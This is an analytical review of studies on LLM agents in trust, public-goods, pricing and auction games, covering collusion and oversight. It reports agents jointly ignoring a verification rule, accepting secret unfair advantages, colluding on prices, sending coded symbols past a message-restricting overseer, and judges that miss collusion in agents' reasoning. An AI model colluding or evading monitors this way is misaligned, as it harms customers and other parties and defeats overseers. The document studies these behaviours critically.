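As among people, agents playing the investor trusted punishers more, and punishers were more trustworthy. The extra trust was a little over half as large as among people, and the amounts the agents sent varied much less. Investors distinguished between punishers and non-punishers only when a separate prompt asked them to consider what kind of person their partner was.

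Cross and colleagues then added a condition that was not in the original experiment, in which the next investor would never learn whether the watcher had punished. Watchers punished 64.8 per cent of the time when the decision was public and 48.9 per cent when it was private. The researchers attribute the 16-point difference to concern for reputation, and the remaining punishment to an intrinsic wish to enforce fairness. They present this as a prediction about people, which experimenters still have to test.

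This interpretation is doubtful even for the agents, because making punishment public also changed its payoff. If the second investor also started with $10, punishers received about $15.00 after tripling and non-punishers about $12.30. A watcher who planned to return nothing would therefore have received $2.70 more by spending $2 on punishment. The agents who punished did not profit, because they returned more as trustees. Both groups kept about $6.70, but the punishers had already spent $2. Still, they had to decide before they knew how the next investor would respond, so some may have punished in the hope of a reward.

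The private punishment rate of 48.9 per cent reflects the characters assigned to the agents more than any fixed motive in GPT-4o. Without characters, the agents punished every time, so publicity could not raise the rate. With characters, the prompt told each agent how inclined it was to cooperate. The characters ranged from a charity director who believes in karma to a ruthless executive, and a cast with more like the executive would presumably have punished less in private.

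A second experiment by Cross and colleagues shows why agents' response to being observed is a poor measure of how much they care about their image. Groups of four agents played six rounds of a public goods game, changing groups each round, and each agent could contribute up to 60 points in total. When agents could send notes about one another to future partners, average contributions rose from 27 to 36 points. When a prompt also told each agent to focus on selfishly maximising its own earnings, contributions fell to 13 points without the notes but only to 30 with them. The effect of the notes therefore rose from about 8 points to 18. If this effect measured concern for image, the agents would have cared more about their image after being told to focus on their own earnings.

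## Cooperation that harms a third party

In the following experiments, cooperation between agents harms another player, a customer or the person who set the task, so it can amount to collusion.

### A rule that no pair could follow

In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) had pairs of agents check each other's work. According to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, each pair worked through ten tasks, such as testing Python code or querying a database. After each task the agents exchanged messages, then each accepted or rejected the other's work. Under the rules, an agent could accept the work only if it had seen the complete log of what its partner did. The logs averaged 5,289 characters and the agents could send at most 1,000 per task, so in practice the rules required them to reject everything.

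The rewards favoured accepting work over rejecting it. According to *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), a follow-up study that used the same game, both agents receive 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was correct. The agents in the original study got 85 to 94 per cent of their tasks right. At 90 per cent, an acceptance earns each agent 9 points on average, compared with 1 for a rejection.

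An agent gains 8 points by accepting, whatever its partner does. Unlike an investor in a trust game, who loses money if the trustee keeps everything, the agent loses nothing if its partner sticks to the rule. It trusts its partner only in the sense that Perret and colleagues use, because it takes the partner's word for something it was supposed to check.

Shi, Zhang and Yang counted a round as collusive when both agents accepted without the logs. Rzeczpospolita reports that collusion occurred at least once in 94 per cent of the task sequences and became the norm in 79 per cent of cases, and that 66 per cent of all rounds were collusive. The ten models tested included versions of GPT-5.6, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek.

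Collusion began in three ways, and the most common one differed by model. Gemini-3.7-Flash agents openly agreed to accept each other's work in 90 per cent of trials, on the grounds that the full log would not fit. In 62.5 per cent of trials with GPT-5.6-Luna, one agent accepted the other's work first, and the other relaxed its own standard after the reward arrived. In 68 per cent of trials with Claude Opus 4.6, both agents decided to ignore the rule without discussing it.

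The last of these involves no agreement, and how much harm any of them did is debatable. The person who set the rule lost a safeguard, since roughly one accepted piece of work in ten was faulty. But an agent that followed the rule would have rejected good work nine times in ten. The prompt also told the agents to maximise their reward while complying with the rule, and those two goals largely conflicted. The agents disobeyed an instruction, but this is a weaker case of collusion than a cartel that overcharges its customers.

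When the researchers awarded points for every acceptance, whether or not the work was correct, collusion between Gemini-3.7-Flash agents fell from 72 per cent to zero. Agents trying only to maximise their score would have accepted every time, so these agents were not simply pursuing points. Rzeczpospolita interprets this to mean that the agents broke the rule only when they could justify it as a way to judge the work correctly. This interpretation is reasonable, but it rests on one model.

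### After the reward stopped

Cahyono tested what keeps this behaviour going once it has started, using GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on the code-testing tasks. Each pair played for the reward until there had been two rounds in which both agents accepted. He saved 15 histories for each model and resumed each one several times, with one change each time, to compare how the same pair behaved under different conditions.

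The table gives the percentage of collusive rounds in the five rounds after each change. A few runs were shorter because the tasks ran out.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 78 | 100 | 97 |
| Reward stops without notice | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Reward stops, past messages deleted | 0 | 100 | 45 |
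| Reward stops, reasons for verdicts deleted | 26 | 99 | 100 |
| Reward stops, private reflections deleted | 66 | 100 | 90 |
| Reward stops, one agent's memory wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward continues, one agent's memory wiped | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| Reward continues, both memories wiped | 12 | 79 | 16 |

The reward was necessary to start the collusion, since pairs that had never received one never colluded, but it was not necessary to sustain it. After the notice that rewards had ended and the rule had not changed, agents had no points to gain by accepting and one clear reason to reject. DeepSeek and Gemini agents carried on almost exactly as before. GPT-6-Luna's rate fell to 56 per cent, but the drop appeared in only 8 of its 15 histories and could be due to chance.

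Cahyono also cut each history before the first joint acceptance, when most of the past verdicts were rejections, and changed the rule to allow verdicts based on a summary. The agents accepted in 88 of their first 90 verdicts, so they could drop a habit of rejecting as soon as the rule allowed it. This suggests they were not merely repeating their earlier moves when they kept accepting after the reward for it ended.

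Penalties also worked less well than the theory of deterrence predicts. Another version kept the reward but deducted 10 points for each acceptance without the full log. An agent certain that its partner's work was right would then get 10 − 10 = 0 for accepting, the same as for rejecting, and a less certain agent would do better to reject. When nobody explained the penalty, the pairs still colluded in 66 per cent of rounds with GPT-6-Luna, 100 per cent with DeepSeek and 98 per cent with Gemini. These runs lasted only four rounds, so the agents may not have worked out why they were losing points. But even when a message named the violation, collusion fell only to 82 per cent with DeepSeek and 86 per cent with Gemini, compared with 19 per cent with GPT-6-Luna.

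Memory mattered far more. Wiping both agents' memories when the reward stopped ended collusion in every history, but deleting only part of the record often did not. GPT-6-Luna's collusion depended on the messages the two agents had exchanged, while DeepSeek could lose any one part of its record and still collude.

In a smaller test with five GPT-6-Luna histories, the agents could see only their last five rounds. Collusion faded as the rewarded rounds became no longer visible, and stopped by the fourth round. Agents that kept their full history still colluded in 72 per cent of rounds up to ten rounds after the reward ended. In Liu and colleagues' games, a long history kept old defections visible, but here it kept visible the rounds in which breaking the rule had been rewarded.

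### Replacing one of the pair

An operator who catches two agents colluding might replace one of them. Cahyono simulated this by wiping one agent's memory but not its partner's. When the reward was stopped, the wiped agent always rejected, so the pair never colluded. Its partner still accepted unverified work in 73 per cent of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99 per cent with DeepSeek and 56 per cent with Gemini.

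Collusion usually returned if the reward continued. The table shows the number of pairs in which both agents accepted in at least two of the five rounds after the replacement. The last row combines all six pairings in which the experienced agent and the newcomer ran on different models.

| Pair | One agent kept its memory | Both agents new |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 15 of 30 | 2 of 15 |
| DeepSeek | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
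| Gemini | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Two different models | 69 of 90 | 38 of 90 |

The experienced agent did not necessarily persuade the newcomer to accept. A pair colludes only when both agents accept, so when one already accepts, only the other has to change. In GPT-6-Luna pairs, newcomers accepted 40 per cent of the time with an experienced partner and 31 per cent with another new agent, but this difference was not consistent across histories. Only Gemini newcomers clearly accepted more often because of their partner, at 49 per cent with an experienced agent compared with 22 per cent with a new one.

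Other tests suggest that the agents had little loyalty to each other. In one, an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether their partner had sent its complete log. The partner lost 10 points if they answered truthfully. Colluding agents had accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work in those rounds, yet they told the auditor the truth all 60 times. In another test, the partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked for a favour in return for an earlier acceptance. Agents accepted wrong work in only 2 of 27 such cases. The agents had apparently learned to accept a summary as good enough evidence, whoever sent it.

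This also explains why the simplest remedy worked, which was to lift the message limit so that the agents could send full logs. When Cahyono did this and planted faults in one agent's work, its colluding partner accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces, and agents with no memory accepted none. To use this remedy, an operator must first recognise that the rule is impossible to follow, which may be hard outside an experiment built around that flaw.

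The persistence rates are probably somewhat higher than they would be for agents in general, because Cahyono studied only pairs that had started colluding within ten rounds. Persistence also varied with the type of task. In a trial on database searches, telling five GPT-6-Luna pairs that the reward had ended reduced collusion to 1 round in 25.

### Accepting an unfair advantage

Agents have an excuse for breaking a rule that is impossible to follow. Zeng and Rudzicz gave agents no such excuse. They offered each agent a secret advantage over the other players, told it the advantage was unfair, and let it refuse.

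The agents played in groups of four. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and may lie about which cards they played, and the next player can challenge the claim. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a polluted river. An agent was offered either a private message channel with one other player or strategic hints that only the two of them would see. Both the agent and its chosen partner had to agree.

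Ten of the twelve models accepted both offers at least 98 per cent of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. The table shows the percentage of the time that six of the models accepted the private channel under different descriptions of it. The neutral description still presented the channel as private and exclusive but didn't call it unfair.

| Model | Described as unfair | Neutral | Ethical concerns raised |
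|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 100 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 100 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 58 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Both models that had refused the unfair offer accepted the same channel when the wording was neutral. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern. A refusal is therefore evidence of how a model responds to the word "unfair", but only weak evidence of whether it would take the advantage. Claude's refusals are especially hard to interpret because it also refused analysis and guidance tools that were equally available to every player. Qwen accepted those tools every time, so it at least distinguished fair offers from unfair ones.

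An agent might reasonably treat anything the game's designer offers as permitted, so Zeng and Rudzicz also tested the models with the designer removed from the description. Eight of the ten models that had accepted the channel still did so at least 96 per cent of the time, but GPT-4.1's acceptance fell to 52 per cent and a small Qwen model's fell to zero. The instruction to win mattered more for some models. Without it, GPT-4.1 accepted the unfair hints 14 per cent of the time instead of 100, though it still always took the channel.

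GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 tried to collude, but at most 5 per cent of their attempts succeeded. They chose Claude as their partner for the hints at least 95 per cent of the time, and Claude refused every invitation.

Where alliances formed, they harmed the other players. Zeng and Rudzicz ran full games with four small open models. In Liar's Bar, the rate at which allies with a private channel made challenges fell from 98 to 31 per cent, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points a game. About three quarters of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other. Nothing enforced these promises, so each ally had to rely on the other to keep them.

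In Cleanup, an index of score equality, where 1 means that everyone earned the same, fell from 0.94 without any tool to 0.67 with the channel and 0.79 with the hints. The channel results are more informative than the hint results because the hints in Liar's Bar told allies not to challenge each other, so agents that didn't challenge their allies were doing what the prompt suggested.

### Collusion in talk and in outcomes

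*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of agents whose members were all supposed to pursue the same goal rather than compete. In one task, agents acting for software engineers divided up a list of jobs. Other tasks involved scheduling meetings and moving patients and supplies between hospital departments.

To measure collusion in what agents do, Nakamura and colleagues use regret. An agent's regret is the best reward it could have got by changing only its own choice, minus the reward it actually got. The advantage of a group of allies is then

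advantage = (average regret of the other agents) − (average regret of the allies).

If the allies each finish 1 point short of their best available result and the others finish 5 points short, the advantage is 4. The researchers also calculate the team's regret, which is how far the total reward falls below the best possible total. A language model reads the messages and rates them for collusion from 0 to 5.

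The advantage measure can miss collusion. Suppose two allies claim the two best jobs and everyone else takes the best of what remains. If the penalty for claiming a taken job is large enough, none of the others could have done better by changing their own choice. Everyone's regret is then zero, and so is the advantage, even though the allies got the best jobs. The team's regret would reveal the collusion only if the total reward also fell.

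In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel, without suggesting that they collude, and compared the results with those of the same team without the channel. The allies' advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models tested, and the researchers conclude that most models show a propensity to collude. But if the channel had no effect, chance alone would produce a rise in about half of the models.

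With the private channel, the average rating of the messages rose by 0.51 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71), so the channel reliably changed what the agents wrote to each other. The allies' average advantage over the rest of the team rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no gain.

Even the change in the messages may be mostly harmless. On one of the rating scales, a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In the paper's example message from this condition, an agent claims a job that suits it and suggests that the two avoid duplicating work. A second channel also gives agents more room to talk, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate this from the effect of secrecy.

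When the prompt told the two agents to maximise their joint reward, the allies' advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models, and the rating of the messages rose by at least a point in 15 models. Some agents planned to collude but then chose actions that did not help them, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". The likely cause, at least for Kimi-K2, was incompetence. Its agents gained little even when they could choose first, because they passed over better options. A more capable model with the same plan might succeed, so these failures are not very reassuring.

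Agents may also gain an advantage without much suspicious talk. Nakamura and colleagues repeated the unprompted test 50 times with GPT-4.1-mini, which had gained a large advantage in the first experiment. The advantage rose by 2.18, while the rating of the messages rose by only 0.13. They chose this model because of its earlier result and did not retest the others on this scale, so the result shows at most that such a gain is possible.

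What a group can achieve also depends on its members. In the hospital task, some allies had instructions to reduce the team's total reward, even at their own expense. The team's regret, on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.16 and 0.30 when these allies included the agent that controlled supplies, and between 0.07 and 0.20 when they all came from ordinary departments.

### Do more cooperative agents collude more?

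An agent that willingly cooperates with a partner might also join it in overcharging a customer. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly, though on a small scale, by putting the same agents through a trust game and a pricing game.

They trained two versions of GPT-4o on 400 worked examples each, all based on a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. The examples chose whatever maximised

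(1 − κ) × (the agent's expected payoff) + κ × (its payoff if its partner used the same strategy).

The "rational" agent, with κ = 0, considered only its own expected payoff, while the "moral" agent, with κ = 0.5, gave equal weight to its own expected payoff and to what would happen if everyone acted as it did.

Players in the trust game made yes-or-no choices. If the investor didn't invest, each player got 30 points. If the investor invested and the trustee shared, each got between 50 and 70, depending on the version. A trustee who kept everything got 80 or 90 and left the investor with 20 or 10. All three agents invested at least 97 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for people, so the agents can be told apart only by their choices as trustee.

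In the pricing game, two sellers of similar products set prices for 300 rounds. Each unit cost them 1 to supply. The competitive price was 1.47 and the price that maximised their joint profit was 1.93, so customers paid more if the sellers cooperated. One prompt emphasised long-run profit, and the other included a reminder that undercutting a rival increases sales. The table gives average prices over the last 20 rounds when both sellers were the same kind of agent.

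| Agent | Shared as trustee | Price, profit prompt | Price, competition prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 95% | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Moral | 88% | 1.64 | 1.44 |
| Rational | 55% | 1.73 | 1.48 |

The original GPT-4o was the most cooperative trustee and charged customers the most. With the profit prompt, its prices were about 80 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the joint maximum. But the moral agent shared much more often than the rational one and charged less under both prompts, so sharing with a partner did not reliably predict overcharging a customer. Three kinds of agent and three runs for each pairing are too few to rule out a general tendency in either direction.

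Lu and colleagues suggest that the moral agent's low prices reflect its moral preferences. Their formula implies the opposite. It asks what a seller would earn if the other seller did the same, and both earn more at 1.93 than at 1.47. Customers do not appear in it at all. With the paper's demand function, two identical sellers who follow the formula in a single round would each charge

p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − (1 + κ)s),

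where s is the share of potential customers who buy from each seller at that price. This gives 1.47 for κ = 0, about 1.71 for κ = 0.5 and 1.93 for κ = 1. The moral agents should therefore have charged more than the competitive price under either prompt, but with the competition prompt they charged less.

The training had evidently not taught either agent to apply its formula consistently. A rational trustee should never share, but the rational agent shared more than half the time. In two versions of the trust game, players equally likely to be investor or trustee would average 50 points whether everyone shared or everyone kept the money. The moral formula therefore favours keeping the money in both versions, but the moral agent shared 30 per cent of the time in one and every time in the other. The moral agent's low prices may be a side effect of the training that has little to do with morality.

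Comparing more models would help. The reasoning model o3-mini, for example, almost never cooperated in the same trust game, but Lu and colleagues did not include it in the pricing game. Researchers could also add a third party to the trust game by multiplying the investment with money taken from a named customer instead of the experimenter. An agent that cooperates only when doing so harms nobody else should then invest less, while one that considers only its partner should invest as much as before.

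## Play when agents are told an overseer is watching

A company whose agents might collude could tell them that someone is watching. If the agents are selfish, this should change their behavior only when the overseer can impose a penalty and the expected penalty exceeds the gain from colluding. But people sometimes behave better in front of a watcher who can do nothing to them, and a model trained on human writing may have learned to do the same.

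### People under observation

Being visible to the experimenter seems to make people more generous in the dictator game, though not clearly in the trust game. Some researchers have claimed that even a picture of eyes can make people more cooperative. In *Cues of being watched enhance cooperation in a real-world setting*, Bateson, Nettle and Roberts (2006) alternated pictures of eyes and flowers in a university coffee room where people paid for drinks through an honesty box. People paid nearly three times as much in the weeks with eyes. Later experiments often found no such effect. Northover and colleagues (2017), in *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity*, pooled them in two meta-analyses and found no overall effect on how much people gave.

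Telling an agent "you are being monitored" is a stronger treatment than showing someone a picture of eyes, because it states that a watcher exists. Still, the history of the eye-picture studies is a good reason to distrust a striking effect from one small experiment.

### Changes in wording

The mildest test is whether a model writes differently when it is told about an observer. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, had four copies of GPT-5.2 debate whether AI is conscious. They ran 100 ten-round debates, 20 under each of five descriptions of who was observing. They measured how much vocabulary variety (the number of different words divided by the total) grew between the first and last rounds.

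| What the prompt said | Growth in variety | Characters per message |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are monitoring you | 24.9% | 1,205 |
| You are being monitored (no institution named) | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An AI system is monitoring you, and no humans are | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is monitoring you | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| Researchers are the audience but are not monitoring you | 17.7% | 1,239 |

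After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference in vocabulary was between the first row and the last. Monitored and unmonitored debates did not differ reliably. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo suggest that human observers affect the model more than an AI observer does, but the difference was about 2 to 3 points and could easily be chance. Messages written for an audience were reliably longer, by about 3 per cent.

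A second run reportedly gave almost identical results. In three of the four repeated conditions, the averages from the two runs matched to a tenth of a percentage point. With 20 debates per average and this much variation between debates, independent runs would typically differ by about 2 points, so the match is too close to be reassuring. Even if the results hold, the debaters had nothing to win or lose, and a richer vocabulary is weak evidence of whether an agent would cheat a partner.

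Agents can also change what they say for reasons closer to those in a game. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) compares what agents said publicly in debates with what they said off the record, given the same information. When an agent had a social reason to agree with someone, its public and private statements diverged. In some private statements, agents said they had agreed publicly because of career risk or access to funding. The audience for the public statements was the other debaters, who had some power over the agent, while the researchers could read everything. The result is therefore more about the opinion of those with influence than about observation from outside.

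### Sellers under government monitoring

Riemer and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, tested observation in a game with payoffs. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open reasoning model, set prices for 300 rounds. The market was the same kind that Lu and colleagues used, with a competitive price of 1.47 and a joint-profit price of 1.93. The measure of collusion was

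profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (maximum joint profit per seller − competitive profit).

Competition gives each seller 22.30 per round and full collusion gives 33.75. A seller that earns 27.36 therefore has a profit gain of 0.44.

The researchers used three prompts. One asked the agent to maximise long-run profit, another added a hint that raising prices together is profitable, and the last told it to collude. They could add to each prompt a statement that the government was monitoring the agent's behaviour, its thoughts or both, to make sure it was not colluding. The statement did not mention a penalty. The table gives the average profit gain over 20 runs, with 95 per cent margins of error.

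| Prompt | No monitoring | Behaviour | Thoughts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 0.44 ± 0.14 | 0.28 ± 0.18 | 0.44 ± 0.23 | 0.28 ± 0.15 |
| Hint to collude | 0.32 ± 0.11 | 0.37 ± 0.19 | 0.62 ± 0.16 | 0.32 ± 0.19 |
| Told to collude | 0.61 ± 0.10 | 0.60 ± 0.15 | 0.53 ± 0.20 | 0.59 ± 0.16 |

Riemer and colleagues conclude that monitoring generally reduced collusion, but only marginally, and even that may overstate the effect. Profit gain fell in seven of the nine monitored conditions, but the average change across all nine was only −0.01. The two largest falls, both 0.16, are within the margin of error of about 0.2 for a difference between two conditions' averages.

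The only large change was in the wrong direction. When the prompt hinted at collusion, telling agents that the government was monitoring their thoughts nearly doubled the profit gain, from 0.32 to 0.62. A gap that big would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand, so it is probably not just the most extreme of nine comparisons. But it is hard to explain as a response to monitoring, because the same sentence had no effect with the plain prompt, and the rise disappeared when agents were also told that the government was monitoring their behaviour. The baseline is odd too, since agents with a hint to collude earned less than agents without one. An unusually low baseline may account for part of the rise, and the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

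The results for prices are slightly different. With the plain prompt, the average price fell from 1.67 to 1.57 when both behaviour and thoughts were monitored. The paper gives the margin of error for the unmonitored price as 0.07 in one table and 0.12 in another. The fall is larger than chance would explain if the margin is 0.07, but not if it is 0.12.

A low profit gain does not always mean that customers are better off. When the prompt told the small model to avoid collusion, its profit gain fell to 0.19 but its average price rose to 1.90. Adding that penalties could be catastrophic for the business raised the price further, to 1.96. The agents were pricing badly, which hurt both their customers and their own profits.

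GPT-5.4, a stronger model, had a profit gain of 0.20 with the plain prompt. When it was given the same instruction to avoid collusion, the gain fell to zero and prices were at the competitive level. The monitoring results come only from the small model, which may have been too weak to act on the warning, so they are poor evidence that a current frontier model would ignore it.

### What an overseer could learn from the reasoning

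An overseer who reads agents' reasoning has to recognise collusion in it. Riemer and colleagues gave each agent's written reasoning to a language model and measured the probability it assigned to the agent colluding. In the condition where profit gain nearly doubled, this probability went from 35.8 to 35.9 per cent. It rose to 42 per cent when the prompt told agents to collude, so the model did detect an explicit plan.

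The researchers then changed the agents' behaviour without changing the prompt. They calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity between 50 moments that had led to more collusion and 50 that had led to less. They added or subtracted multiples of that difference while the model was writing, a technique called steering. The model's profit gain ranged from 0.01 to 0.78 under steering, while the judge's estimate stayed between 32 and 34 per cent.

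Other judges did no better. On a scale from 1 to 10, Llama-3.3-70B gave the most competitive agents 7.6 for collusion and the most collusive ones 3.2. This may be because the judges treated matching a competitor's price as a sign of collusion. Sellers' reasoning can look much the same whether they match each other at 1.49, which is hard competition, or at 1.90, which is not.

This is good evidence that a model's reasoning can fail to match the prices it sets. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use, because steering directly changes the model's internal activity. An overseer in this market would still do better to look at the prices.

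### An auction with two kinds of pressure

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) let the overseer impose a penalty. Five buyers and five sellers, all running on GPT-4.1, traded an unnamed metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. Each agent could post one offer per round, and when a bid was at least as high as an ask, the trade took place at the price halfway between them. Each seller could also send one message per round to all the other sellers.

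In the oversight condition, another model read the messages and scored them from 1 (no collusion) to 4 (high collusion). The researchers warned sellers in the prompt that they were being monitored and would lose their trading licences if found to be colluding. The actual penalty was milder. After the first score of 4, the researchers limited each message from every seller to five characters for the rest of the session and repeated the threat about licences in the prompt.

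In the urgency condition, the sellers' prompt included a message from their chief executive. It said that management was tracking the average price of each seller's completed trades and would decommission sellers that did not maintain healthy margins. The table gives averages with 95 per cent intervals.

| Condition | Trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers can talk | $90.5 (88.1 to 92.9) | $451 (381 to 521) |
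| Sellers cannot talk | $87.7 (86.2 to 89.7) | $613 (385 to 919) |
| Can talk, overseer | $86.2 (85.2 to 87.3) | $365 (258 to 481) |
| Can talk, urgency | $96.3 (95.8 to 96.6) | $378 (200 to 593) |
| Can talk, overseer and urgency | $96.2 (95.7 to 96.6) | $450 (326 to 579) |

Prices fell by about $4 because of the overseer. A separate model rated each seller's private reasoning, excluding the messages, for signs of coordination. These ratings were lower with the overseer, particularly in later rounds, so the sellers had changed more than the wording of their messages.

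Being watched probably did not cause the change. Despite the warning, sellers began by openly discussing prices, and they colluded less after the overseer restricted their messages. The price with an overseer was also close to the price when sellers could not talk. The simplest explanation is that the penalty removed their means of coordinating. Some sellers kept trying within the five-character limit, sending symbols such as "~" and "↓", apparently to suggest holding or lowering prices. Testing an overseer that scored messages but never restricted them would show the effect of the warning alone.

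The competitive baseline is also uncertain. Agrawal and colleagues set it at $90 because that is halfway between the sellers' cost and the buyers' value. But with five identical buyers and five identical sellers, any price from $80 to $100 would let everyone trade. The experiment is therefore better evidence that prices fell under oversight than that the original prices were collusive.

Coordination ratings were very high from the start. Urgency raised prices by almost $6, while adding the overseer made almost no difference to them. Agrawal and colleagues interpret this as sellers giving more weight to pressure from their superior than to the risk of punishment.

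However, the chief executive was also an overseer who could impose a penalty. One overseer read messages and the other tracked prices, so a seller could satisfy both by charging a high price and writing nothing incriminating. This didn't require collusion. The chief executive's score counted only completed trades, so a seller could do well on it by waiting for a good price. Dividing profits by the average margin suggests that sellers completed roughly 23 of a possible 150 trades under urgency and 43 without it. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that sellers may simply have become more reluctant to lower their prices.

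### Fines too small to deter

Riemer and colleagues also added a warden to their pricing game, another copy of the small DeepSeek model that could fine the sellers. They tested it with two sellers and with three, under each of the three prompts. Profit gain fell in three of the six comparisons and rose in the other three.

This may be because the fines were small. With two sellers and the plain prompt, fines took about 4 per cent of profits, or roughly 1.1 per round, while the sellers earned about 4.5 more per round than they would have under competition. Colluding would have been more profitable even if it had always led to that fine and competing had always avoided it. Small fines were likely because the warden was instructed to fine as little as possible and to have minimal impact on the firms' profitability.

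This is the closest available comparison of overseers with and without power in the same game. Sellers told that the government was monitoring them had a profit gain of 0.28 ± 0.18, compared with 0.39 ± 0.22 for sellers who paid fines. The difference could easily be due to chance. Riemer and colleagues note that concurrent work by Syrnikov and colleagues got better results in a game where firms choose quantities instead of prices, although profits there stayed above the competitive level.

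### A manager who can punish

In other experiments, the overseer is one of the players. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) added a manager to a public goods game with five agents. Each agent had 20 tokens per round, and the game multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally. The manager saw each agent's contribution, while the others saw only the total. The manager could spend up to 10 tokens per round on punishment, where each token took three from the target, and had a similar budget for rewards.

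An agent that keeps all 20 tokens instead of contributing them gains 13.6 tokens, because each token contributed returns only 0.32 to the contributor. The manager can take that much away by spending 5 tokens, so it can deter two free riders at a time but not three. A selfish manager might still prefer to save its tokens.

Grok 3 showed the paper's most dramatic increase in cooperation, and most of it occurred when agents could talk but had no manager. It cooperated 16 per cent of the time with neither communication nor a manager, about 95 per cent with communication alone, and 100 per cent with both. Qwen Plus's rates in the same three conditions were 0 per cent, 62 per cent, and between 56 and 76 per cent.

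Groups of mixed models give a fairer comparison because they could talk with or without a manager. With an elected manager, all six mixes cooperated at least 99 per cent of the time. Without one, the rate fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the five mixes that included Qwen, and by half a point in the other. The manager evidently helped where there was a persistent free rider to control. These rates count any contribution above zero as cooperation. Seyedin and colleagues ran each condition only five times and give no margins of error.

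They also compare one of their findings to the effect of watching eyes, but they did not test cues of being watched. The manager could always see every contribution, and they varied who could see the manager's punishments. In the first version, everyone saw the punishments and the reasons for them. In the second, only the target knew. In the third, the target lost tokens without learning who had taken them or why. The table shows how often agents broke their promises about contributions in the first and third versions.

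| Model | Everyone sees punishments | Anonymous punishments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 2.4% |
| Grok 3 | 0% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| Qwen Plus | 21.4% | 21.7% |

Seyedin and colleagues conclude that accountability keeps most models honest. But the increases in broken promises are small for five runs, and there is another explanation. Agents that never see a punishment or the reason for it have less chance to learn what the manager punishes, so they may have broken more promises because they did not know they could be punished for it, even though the manager was watching just as closely.

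### A regulator with its own interests

An overseer's power has little effect if using it isn't worthwhile. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) models this problem as a game with three players, all running on GPT-4o or all on Mistral Large. A user decides whether to adopt an AI system, a developer decides whether to make it safe, and a regulator decides whether to enforce the rules.

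The developer earns 4 points if the user adopts the system. It loses 0.5 points by making the system safe and 1.5 if it is caught with an unsafe one, so it does better to comply if the regulator enforces the rules more than a third of the time. But the regulator loses 0.5 or 5 points by enforcing, depending on the version, and earns a reward only when it catches a violation. A selfish regulator that expects compliance will stop enforcing, and the developer then has no reason to comply.

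In another version, the user can see the regulator's reputation and adopts the system only if the regulator enforces the rules. The regulator also earns 4 points when the user adopts, so it has a reason to enforce even when there are no violations to find. This should solve the problem when the regulator loses only a few points by enforcing, but when it loses 5, more than the 4 it earns from adoption, only a large enough reward for catching violators would make up the difference.

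In single-round games with conditional trust, where the user's trust depended on reputation, GPT-4o agents trusted and complied more, even when enforcement was expensive. With Mistral Large agents, users tended to refuse the system, developers tended to break the rules and regulators tended to let them, even when enforcement was cheap and would have been profitable. When the user's trust did not depend on reputation, Mistral agents often trusted, complied and enforced, even when enforcement was expensive.

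GPT-4o developers and regulators started out cooperative but became less so over ten rounds. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the models were combining the payoffs with information about real regulators from their training data, which is plausible but untested. The experiment shows that a reform that should make an overseer more reliable can have the opposite effect when a language model plays the overseer. Every version included a regulator, so we can't infer how developers would behave without one.

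### The missing trust game

Nobody appears to have published a trust game in which AI agents play both with and without an outside overseer. Capra and colleagues' trust game had human players and no overseer, and the notice in Jung and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma was about future opponents, not an overseer.

The overseers in the games with payoffs also differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of their power. The government monitor had no power and little effect. The warden could fine sellers, but it didn't fine them enough. The auction overseer made a clear difference, probably by cutting off communication, and the manager helped in groups with a persistent free rider.

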